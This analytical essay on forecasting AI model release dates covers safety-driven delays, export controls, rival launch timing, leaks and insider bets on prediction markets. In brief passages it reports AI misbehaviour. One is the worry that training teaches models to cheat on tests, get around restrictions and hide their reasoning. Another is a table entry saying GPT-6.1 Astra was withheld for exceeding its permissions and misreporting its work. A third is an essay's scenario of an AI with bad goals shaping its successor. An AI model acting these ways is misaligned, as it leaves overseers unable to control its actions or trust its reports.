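On 30 November Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which many headlines reduced to a delay of the next Claude. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives a fuller account, with three separate measures:

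- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

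Customers kept access to the models they were already using. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

Accounts of the second measure differ. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, opened by saying that Anthropic "has paused" general releases, as if the pause were still in force. The Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers only the training delay. Tech Trenches describes a hold on "some newer models". The pause can't have applied to every new model throughout the autumn, because Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It probably applied only to models more capable than Fable 5.2, or had ended by then, but these accounts don't show which.

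The training delay and a pause on general releases affect forecasts differently. Anthropic could build a Fable 5.3 on an existing base, so the training delay need not affect it, but a pause on general releases could block it until the pause ends. Both could delay a new generation of models.

The training delay sets an earliest date for that generation. If training starts on 1 January 2027 after a delay of "at least six weeks", Anthropic had originally planned to begin no later than 20 November. If Anthropic matches the fastest figures from other developers, 89 days for pretraining and 30 days for everything else, the delay moves the earliest launch from 19 March to 30 April. If training starts at the end of January and pretraining takes 95 days and everything else two months, the model arrives in early July.

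According to Amodei, no security incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next Claude model. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. This work prepares for a gate, as OpenAI's early work on biology did, and could save time later if the new model crosses a threshold.

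Anthropic also will not use a new frontier model for research on making models more capable during the first 14 days after training it, which delays the next generation. Two weeks per generation is a short delay, but Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, so only Anthropic knows whether it postponed anything. But the same post accepts that something was delayed. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, dated 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to a new base model, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A forecaster who read the filing could have allowed for the delay five weeks before 30 November.

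A six-week delay may also set a developer back further than it used to. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company would make about as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in twelve. It would also reach its next capability threshold sooner.

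Some models may never be released publicly. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The two main worries, relayed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, are that training teaches models to cheat on tests and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. A compromise is to offer such a model only through business, scientific and mathematical products, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

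Neither company has announced a policy of this kind. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that the company might slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. These statements justify raising the probability that each company's most capable model will not be released. They are much weaker evidence about whether the public will get some new Claude or GPT model, since Anthropic held back Mythos and released Fable.

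### Government gates

Before 2026, the clearest evidence of governments delaying models came from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that 11% of these came to the European Union later than to the United States, or not at all. For the United Kingdom, the figure was 7%. These total 68 cases, which seems to count a model twice if its developer withheld it from both markets.

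The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The usual problem was data protection law, particularly the rules on training with personal data. It affected models that handle images, audio or live video more than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models applied only for the last ten months of the data, and regulators could not yet enforce them. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

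This finding is tentative because the researchers relied on public sources, and a company in a dispute with a regulator has a reason to blame the regulator for a product that wasn't ready. Meta was the most affected of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU, so the overall rate partly reflects Meta's products and legal strategy.

These delays rarely change the answer to a release-date question, because most such questions don't require access in Europe. Manifold's GPT-5 question, which listed nine countries, was an exception. The delays also seldom affected the best models. The UK never waited for the model that led Epoch's capability index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was in the lead, but developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start. The researchers found no public release from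 the first five months of 2026 that came late to either market.

They suggest that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier for Europeans, which is consistent with the Fable 5 directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Unlike a European data protection rule, the directive removed the model everywhere, so if it had arrived a few days earlier, it could have changed how almost any contract resolved.

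In the cases so far, US officials have used export-control orders and requests to limit launches. Several developers have also signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. A formal review that every model must pass is still a proposal. In his November essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a power to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had already said, after the Fable 5 order, that it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

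Such a law might not delay many launches. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory tests but points out that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, and doubts that the results have any consequences. A test that nobody can fail would delay a release by a few weeks at most, and developers could schedule around it. A regulator with the power to refuse a release would add a risk that forecasters couldn't estimate from training schedules or launch history. But a published procedure with deadlines would probably be easier to forecast than a letter that arrives without warning.

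### Four outcomes

After a safety review, a developer may release a model on time, release it somewhat late, limit it to approved users, or never release it under its expected name. The main cases since 2025 are grouped by outcome below.

| Model | Trigger | Time lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Possible help with biological weapons | Less than a week | Short delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Two months until Fable 5, or four by Amodei's count | Restricted release |
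| Claude Fable 5 | Suspected jailbreak | 18 days under export controls | No delay, but suspended after launch |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | Up to 13 days | Restricted release, then public |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber rating | Up to 27 days after the finding | Short delay, with some functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its permissions and misreporting its work | 17 to 47 days until GPT-6.2 | No release under that name |

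The table leaves out most launches, because launches that pass without trouble are rarely reported as safety decisions. Estimating how often safety decisions delay or stop a release requires a list that includes them. OpenAI is known to have planned ten main releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra, counting GPT-6.1. Seven came out with no publicly known delay at a gate, one began as a restricted release, one came out late, and one was never released.

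One cancellation in ten planned models suggests a 10% probability that the next planned model won't be released, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. This estimate applies only to models the company already plans to launch. The risk must be higher for a name that outsiders have guessed from the numbering, since the company may never have planned to use it.

All three affected releases are among the last four on the list. If three cases fell at random among ten releases, this would happen about 3% of the time (4 of the 120 possible combinations). That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the last four were chosen for comparison after it was known where the cases fell. OpenAI may also have become more open about delays since July, when it had to account for a serious incident. Even so, a forecaster should probably give the record since June 2026 more weight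 than the year before it.

### Do the gates now bind?

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that safety decisions now constrain release dates. OpenAI cancelled it despite having a target month for the release and a model that was better at complex work. OpenAI also says that its new security standards caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and it estimates that monitoring takes extra computation equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Its two longest gaps between main releases in 2026, 77 and 75 days, both included a safety decision. One ended with the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 during the other.

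The public still got new models at about the usual pace. Astra came out after an average interval, and Anthropic's Fable releases were spaced about the same as its earlier Opus models. Tech Trenches notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown. In most of these cases, safety decisions changed who could use the strongest version and which functions were switched on. The developer kept the dangerous abilities for approved users and sold the rest to everyone else.

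The second view fits the launches of 2026 better, at least for questions about whether a company will release any new flagship by a given date. Safety decisions have usually delayed those releases by a few weeks, and GPT-6.2 shows that a cancelled model can be replaced within two months. Safety decisions matter much more for questions about one named model or its full abilities. Mythos and GPT-6.1 were both finished or nearly finished, and a forecaster who knew this could still have lost money betting on either.

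This judgment rests on about half a dozen cases at two companies, nearly all from a single year, and we know of them only because somebody chose to disclose them. If a developer quietly delays a launch by three weeks after a bad test, nobody outside will count it as a safety delay. A developer can also blame safety for a delay caused more by weak results or a shortage of chips, since that sounds better to customers and regulators. Hidden safety delays make the count too low and mislabeled delays make it too high, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

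It is also too early for the postponed training to have affected launch dates. OpenAI did not restart its largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August, and Anthropic's next generation was unlikely to be released before March 2027 even on its original schedule. If safety gates at the training stage slow releases, the first clear sign would be an unusually long gap between releases in the spring or summer of 2027.

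## How do rivals, investors and launch events move the date?

Once a model has passed or nearly passed its developer's safety tests, the launch date is largely a business decision. Launching now brings revenue and attention. The developer can instead wait to improve the model and find faults, but a rival may release something better in the meantime.

### One more week

The company does better to launch now than in a week's time if

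R + h × L > Q + s × D

On the left, R is the extra income from selling the model a week sooner, h is the chance that a rival overtakes it during that week, and L is the loss from being overtaken. On the right, Q is the value of a week's improvements, s is how much another week of testing cuts the chance of a serious failure, and D is the damage such a failure would do.

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or $1.25 billion a week. Customers pay most of that with or without a new model. If a new model would raise weekly revenue by 2%, R is roughly $25 million.

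The other figures here are invented. If h is 40% and L is $50 million, launching now is worth $45 million. If a week's improvements are worth $20 million and a week's testing cuts the chance of a $10 billion failure by 0.1 percentage points (s), waiting is worth $30 million, so the company should launch. If no rival is close to a release and h is only 5%, launching is worth $27.5 million, so the company should wait. If testers find a fault that raises s to 1 percentage point, waiting is worth $120 million, and the company should wait even if a rival is certain to launch that week.

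Outsiders can often tell whether one of these amounts has risen or fallen, even though they can't measure it. Q probably shrinks as post-training goes on. It is small for a company that launches every two months, because improvements that miss this release can go into the next one. A rival's launch can make a company release a model sooner if it is already in testing, but it can't shorten pretraining much.

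R and L depend on how fast customers switch. Within about two weeks of its launch, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. This comparison excludes spending on Anthropic's other models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, weekly spending on OpenAI's models exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

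That is fast, but some investors told Reuters that large companies take a long time to replace a supplier, and others expected the lead to keep changing. Ramp's older figures, in Infobae's *OpenAI desafía a Anthropic con la IA “más inteligente del mundo”* (2026), show Anthropic's market share rising from 4% in January 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, an average of only about half a percentage point a week.

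### Are close launches a coincidence?

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* called the launches "synchronized". Other pairs of launches look synchronized too, but with this many launches, some are bound to fall close together by chance.

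In the spring of 2026 the median gap between launches across the industry was 10 days. If launches came at random at that rate, the chance of a seven-day window with no launch would be

0.5^(7/10) ≈ 62%

which leaves 38% for at least one. (A median of 11 days gives 36%.) A launch looks suspicious whether the rival's came just before or just after it, so the relevant window is really about 14 days, and the chance rises to 62%. GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, but a random date would have some launch in the previous 23 days about 80% of the time. Counting smaller models makes coincidences practically certain: Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, describes a month in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than a dozen models.

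A fairer test compares only the two companies' top models: OpenAI's seven main releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Opus launches up to April 2026 and Fable launches after that. Of the 342 days from the first OpenAI release to the last, 75 (22%) were within a week of an Anthropic launch. By chance, one or two of OpenAI's seven releases would fall on those days. Three did: GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as an Anthropic launch, GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.5 a week after Opus 4.7. Chance alone would produce three or more about 18% of the time.

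That is unremarkable, but the result depends on the window. An eight-day window also includes GPT-6.2 Astra, and the probability of a result at least this extreme drops to 7%. A two-day window includes only two releases, and the probability is 9%. The launches may be slightly closer together than chance would produce, but seven releases are too few to tell, especially when one can choose the window after seeing the dates.

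Whether a launch came early for its company is at least as informative. OpenAI's main releases came an average of 57 days apart, and Opus releases 82 days apart. This section also uses the Opus average as the standard for Fable.

| Launch | Nearby event | Days since the company's previous release | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days earlier | 28 or 29 (average 57) | Anonymous sources say OpenAI hurried it; OpenAI denies this |
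| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, same day | 56 (average 57) | Inference from the dates |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, 7 days earlier | 49 (average 57) | Inference from the dates |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, 2 days earlier | 56 (average 57) | Inference from the market |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's investor roadshow, 1 day later | 69 (average 82) | Anonymous sources, seven weeks before |
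| GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic's planned market debut, 2 days later | 75 (average 57) | Inference from the dates |

Only GPT-5.2 stands out as early, and even that isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.4 came only 28 days after the release before it. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is uncertain by a day because sources date GPT-5.1 to either 12 or 13 November 2025.

### The case of GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 is also the launch with the most reporting on motive. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red", which moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed several other projects. The Verge's sources called GPT-5.2 OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3 and expected it on 9 December, according to Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* adds that OpenAI had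 planned the launch for later in December. Some employees apparently wanted to postpone it and keep improving the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025).

OpenAI launched it on 11 December and rejected this account. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason the model came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Simo also denied that the model was rushed and said the company works on several models at a time.

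The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a company can spend months building a model and then bring its launch forward by a week or two once a rival pulls ahead. Simo's denial does cover the choice of week, so the accounts still disagree, but only about a small shift. If the original plan was for later in December, competition moved GPT-5.2 by 20 days at most. That is probably the best available guide to how far a rival can pull a launch forward, though it comes from a model that testers already had.

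The other pairs have plausible explanations that don't involve one company reacting to the other. In the week of the February launches, OpenAI and Anthropic were quarrelling over their advertisements for that Sunday's Super Bowl (Fortune, 2026). Both may have wanted a new product out before their advertisements ran, which would have put the launches close together even if neither company knew the other's plans.

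OpenAI announced on 1 September that its safeguards for Astra were sufficient. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, but the end of OpenAI's safety review explains Astra's timing at least as well as Fable's release does. If either company timed its launch around the other's, it may have been Anthropic, since OpenAI had been telling the public for a month that Astra was coming.

### Share sales

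Reuters reported on 19 September that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Three people familiar with the matter gave that motive, which makes this stronger evidence than a journalist's inference from the timing. Anthropic declined to comment. The report didn't name the model, which could have been Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched three days later, or Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

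Anthropic's roadshow, in which executives present the company to investors, began on 10 November, according to IT Masters Mag's *Anthropic presenta Claude 5.2 a días de una IPO histórica*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* presents the launch as an attempt to strengthen the company's position before its stock market debut. That is a reasonable guess, but Fable 5.2 came 13 days earlier than expected from the Opus average, which is within the normal variation of that series. The share sale may have moved the launch by a few days or not at all.

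A company selling shares has reason to care when it releases a model. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each listed company's share price moves with growth in AI use, then compared the most and least exposed companies over five-day windows around model releases. The most exposed outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% around releases from frontier developers, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard market factors, though the adjusted figure is only marginally significant. The response to other releases was weaker. Because the study covers only listed companies, it shows that investors react to frontier launches but not how much a launch adds to the developer's own value.

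Investors can also give a company reason to delay a model. Rising interest rates had made them care more about when Anthropic would turn a profit, and Reuters's sources said the company was weighing spending on new models against profitability.

Share sales are hard for forecasters to use because their dates also move. Reuters had expected marketing for Anthropic's share sale to begin in mid-October at the earliest, but it began almost four weeks after that. Infobae partly attributed Astra's launch to OpenAI's approaching IPO, but eight days later Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

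### Conferences, weekdays and holidays

Developers sometimes launch models at their own conferences. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at its first developer conference in May 2025, and Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on the opening day of its I/O conference in May 2026. OpenAI mostly doesn't do this with its best models, and none of its main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra came at DevDay, its annual developer event. According to *The AI Landscape* (2026), the new model at the 2026 DevDay was GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost a fifth as much per token as Astra. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra the day before. A conference is therefore a good reason to expect some new model, but a weaker reason to expect the flagship.

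OpenAI's choice of weekday is much more regular. It launched six of its seven main releases since December 2025 on a Thursday, so five of the six gaps between them are exact multiples of seven days. Extending a contract's deadline from Wednesday to Thursday can therefore add more probability than the following six days combined. Same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic are also less surprising, because Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on Thursdays too.

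The exception was GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on Tuesday 17 November. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading that Thursday, according to Exame's *Às vésperas de estrear na bolsa, dona do Claude lança sua IA* (2026). OpenAI may have wanted to launch before the listing, or to avoid competing with the biggest technology story of the month. In either case, the listing would have moved the launch by two days. Bloomberg noted that the dates were close but reported no motive, and a single Tuesday launch could have many other causes.

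The year-end holidays seem to matter more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in the month to 11 December 2025, then launched no new flagship for 56 days. That gap alone is weak evidence, because if the eleven launches of that winter and spring had fallen at random, at least one gap that long would have appeared about 40% of the time. But the previous two winters were similar. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023 and OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, and in both winters the three companies released no other flagship between Christmas and the last days of January.

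A holiday pause in launches matters for contracts that end on 31 December. On 17 November 2026, a forecast with a rising hazard (k = 2) gave a 37% chance of another main OpenAI release by the end of the year. Assuming that OpenAI launches nothing after 20 December lowers the chance to 23%. The best estimate is probably between the two, because a company that wants to avoid launching during the holidays may bring a release forward.

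### Reasons to wait

A shortage of computing capacity can delay wider access to a model. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI needed more capacity before it could offer Astra beyond the first group of businesses, and expected that to take days. Such a shortage is more likely to stagger access than to stop an announcement, so it matters most for contracts that require public access.

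Companies can also release a model to some users before it is ready for others. Axios reported that OpenAI gave subscribers GPT-5.5 while it was still adding cybersecurity protections to the version for developers. Most resolution rules would count the launch to subscribers as the release.

The effect of reputation is harder to judge. In early 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had "screwed up" the quality of GPT-5.2's writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He blamed a decision to put coding and reasoning first, not haste, and promised that later versions would fix it. If a company can deal with an embarrassing fault by apologizing and correcting it in the next release, it has little reason to delay a launch to avoid one. A dangerous fault would do the company far more damage. Anthropic's head of research product management,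 Dianne Penn, used the phrase "Pacing is not like pausing" to describe the company's approach to Fable 5.2, which it tested for longer than earlier models.

A developer may also want to use the model internally before releasing it. Altman wrote that OpenAI had shipped GPT-5.3-Codex much faster by using GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company can keep using a model after launching it, so internal use is a reason to delay only if the launch would hold back the company's research or help its rivals. A launch can do both, because customers use chips that researchers need and rivals can use the model for their own research. Both problems should grow as models get better at AI research, which would lengthen the wait between internal use and public release.

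### Is a long internal lead harmful?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that developers should not delay a public launch unless they also slow development and internal use. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February, 105 days before the public got the related Fable 5.

The argument is that if an AI system does most of the research on the next model, its goals will shape that model's goals. A system with bad goals could therefore do the decisive damage while only the company's staff have access to it, and a safety check before the public launch would come too late. Holding back the launch also leaves the public and outside researchers unaware of what the best models can do, and concentrates power in the few companies that have them.

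The essay also gives the case for holding models back. Delay makes it harder for people to misuse a model in the short term and gives people who defend computer systems a head start. Rivals can use a public model for their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. A delayed launch might also be a first step towards slowing development. The essay tentatively concludes that Mythos should probably have come out soon after training, and that the benefits of early release outweigh the risks for models at its level.

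The argument is strongest for systems that can do most AI research without people. For a model whose main danger is its hacking ability, the case for giving defenders a few months' head start seems stronger than it does in the essay. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer short delays, because a model that only their staff can use brings in no direct revenue. A forecaster should expect that pressure to keep the time between internal use and release short for most models, but allow for much longer delays when a model is unusually dangerous or unusually useful for research.

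## What can be learned from company statements, leaks and insider trading?

Outsiders sometimes get a hint about a particular launch, such as a promise from the chief executive, an unfamiliar model name in a cloud provider's logs, or a sudden run of bets. How much a hint should change a forecast depends on how often that kind of hint appears before a launch and how often it appears when no launch follows.

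### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares those two frequencies over a fixed period, such as the next month:

LR = P(signal | launch) / P(signal | no launch)

To apply it, a forecaster turns the probability into odds (the probability divided by one minus itself), multiplies by the ratio, and turns the result back. Suppose the chance of a launch next month is 30%, and a signal with a ratio of 4 appears:

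0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

0.43 × 4 ≈ 1.71

1.71 / (1 + 1.71) ≈ 63%

Counting cases gives the same answer. If 30 out of 100 such months have a launch, and the signal appears in 60% of those months and 15% of the others, it appears in 18 months with a launch and 10.5 without one. The probability of a launch when the signal appears is therefore 18 out of 28.5, or 63%.

Not finding a signal is also evidence. In this example, the signal is missing from 40% of months with a launch and 85% of months without one, a likelihood ratio of 0.47. A forecaster who starts at 30%, looks for the signal and doesn't find it should therefore drop to 17%.

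Two independent signals, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the 30% to 87%. But two articles about the same screenshot are one signal, and multiplying by the ratio twice is probably the easiest way to become overconfident. The ratio's denominator is also hard to estimate, because people remember the hints that came true and rarely record those that didn't.

### Executives' promises

The table compares Altman's public statements about GPT-5 and Elon Musk's about Grok 5, the next model generation planned by his company, xAI, with what happened.

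| Date | Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 in "months" | Launched after 176 days |
| 4 April 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 in "a few months" | Launched after 125 days |
| June 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 probably in the summer | Launched 7 August |
| August 2025 | Musk: Grok 5 before the end of the year | Not released by then |
| November 2025 | Musk: Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Not released by then |

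Altman's statements all proved correct, but the first two were so vague that they could hardly have been wrong, and they were most useful for ruling out an immediate launch. His estimates in weeks have been more informative. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days after he promised it in "weeks", o3 came out 12 days after he promised it in "a couple of weeks", and GPT-5.5 came out about a month after his "few weeks" memo to staff.

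Musk gave firmer dates and missed them, including a promise to release Grok 3 by the end of 2024. It came out in February 2025. If an executive names an ambitious date whether or not the model is on schedule, the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the forecast.

### Reports, test sites and safety clearances

Press reports citing unnamed sources have been more accurate, at least when they give a specific day. The Verge's sources were off by only two days on GPT-5.2. Reports of a plan without a date are harder to use. Reuters's September report that Anthropic was considering a new model could have referred to either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which came out almost seven weeks apart.

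A rumour can correctly suggest that a launch is near but name the wrong model. allin-predictions.pages.dev (2025), a site that grades recorded predictions, lists a speaker repeating a rumour on 26 April 2024 that GPT-5 would come out "any day, week or month". The site marks the prediction wrong, as GPT-5 came out more than 15 months later. But OpenAI released GPT-4o 17 days after the remark, so the rumour may have been about a real launch.

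A few days after that remark, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of different models. It had no named developer, and many users guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. OpenAI staff later confirmed that a model with a very similar name on the site was GPT-4o. In April 2025 an anonymous model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. It was an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched within two weeks. A model that people can try on a test site is better evidence than a name in a log, because it shows that the developer has a working model. But developers can test versions they never release, and the anonymous models that people remember are mostly those that became products.

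A published safety clearance is the strongest of these signals, but it leaves forecasters little time to act. Astra's came two days before release, and a system card is usually published at the same time as the model. The clearance also has to cover public access. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon with a leading benchmark score before the public could use it, and Zvi complained in *AI #192* that people might have to wait weeks to try it. Such an announcement is excellent evidence that a model exists, but it would not settle a contract on the model's release.

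The ratios below are rough judgments about a public launch within a month.

| Signal | What it has preceded | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safety clearance for public release | GPT-6 Astra, by 2 days | 20 or more |
| Press report naming a day or week | GPT-5.2, which came 2 days after the reported date | 5 to 10 |
| Anonymous model on a public test site | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by about two weeks | 3 to 6 |
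| Model name in code or a cloud console | Claude Opus 4.6, by days; Claude Sonnet 5, by five months | 2 to 4 |
| Executive's promise in months or quarters | GPT-5, by four to six months; no Grok 5 by either date | 1 or less |

### The Claude 5 leak

On the weekend of 31 January 2026, a screenshot of an error log from Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, began circulating on X. It contained the name claude-sonnet-5@20260203, for a model that Anthropic had not announced. Within 48 hours, according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026), people had added benchmark results, prices and a codename, Fennec, and had found signs of another unreleased model, Opus 4.6, on the same servers. Polymarket traders then put the chance of Claude 5 being released by 31 March at 86%. Moving from 50% to 86% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of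 about 6.

The technical evidence was a difference between two error codes. A web server normally returns 404 when it can't find something and 403 when it refuses access. A 403 for an unannounced model suggests that someone has registered its name, but not that the model is finished or that the company will sell it under that name.

The date in the string was no clearer. In *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Leak*, Marco noted that the string followed Anthropic's usual pattern and gave the example of Opus 4.5, whose full name ends in 20251101. But that wasn't a launch date, since Opus 4.5 launched 23 days later, on 24 November 2025. In *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, Çıtak (2026) took 3 February as the date of an internal checkpoint. That doesn't fit well either, because the screenshot was circulating before 3 February, and a checkpoint finished that day could not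 yet have existed. The date may have been planned, or somebody may have invented the string.

Anthropic did not release a Claude 5 model on 3 February. Two days later it launched Opus 4.6, which Google offered on Vertex AI the same day (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*). The next Sonnet was version 4.6, which Google Cloud lists with a release date of 17 February and an identifier that contains no date. The first public model with a 5 in its name was Fable 5, released on 9 June. Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, 147 days after the 3 February date in the string.

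The 31 March contract almost certainly settled No. Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by May 31, 2026?* shows it at 0 cents on 25 April, and Anthropic had released nothing called Claude 5 by the deadline. The price had already fallen before then. prediction-markets-site.pages.dev's *Will Claude 5 be released by March 31, 2026?* lists it at between 3% and 4%, with $997,000 traded. That page also gives the settlement date as 25 March, which can't be right for a No, since Anthropic still had six days to release the model. A forecast of 86% got a Brier score of 0.74, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

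The leak was good evidence that Anthropic was about to launch something, but poor evidence of what it would be called, which the contract depended on. Opus 4.6, which people had spotted by name, came within days, and Sonnet 4.6 came within about two and a half weeks. The model in the log may have been Sonnet 4.6 under a working title, though that is a guess. If traders had put 95% on some new Claude being released by the end of March and 50% on Anthropic calling it Claude 5, the contract's price would have been about 48%.

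Traders later became much more cautious. A mid-May copy of Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* gave a 6% chance of release by 31 May, 18% by 30 June and 81% by 30 September. That implied a 12% chance for June, the month Fable 5 came out. On 8 June, the day before that launch, Kalshi's market gave a 62% chance of release before July, according to a copy in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* The same copy shows 99% for a release before September but only 88% for one before October, so at least some of its prices were unreliable.

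Even a genuine leak may not show when a model will be released. Anthropic confirmed the March leak about Mythos, but a contract on a release by the end of that month finished at 0 cents, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, and the public waited 75 days for Fable 5.

### Bets by insiders

A developer's employees may know the launch date before any of these signals appear. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's report that Fidji Simo told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. WIRED called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, so the trades may not have concerned a model's release.

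In the other prominent case, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he looked up confidential company data, bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 on which people would top Google's list of the year's searches, and made about $1.2 million. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that Google placed him on leave and called betting with such information a serious breach of its policies. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he has asked the court to dismiss the charges.

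So neither case shows that an employee bet on the launch date of a model. The evidence for that comes from patterns in the trades, which Polymarket records on a public ledger without the names of the account holders. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets on OpenAI events since March 2023 as suspicious, based on the accounts' age, trading history and bet sizes. Some of these positions were bets on the release date of GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

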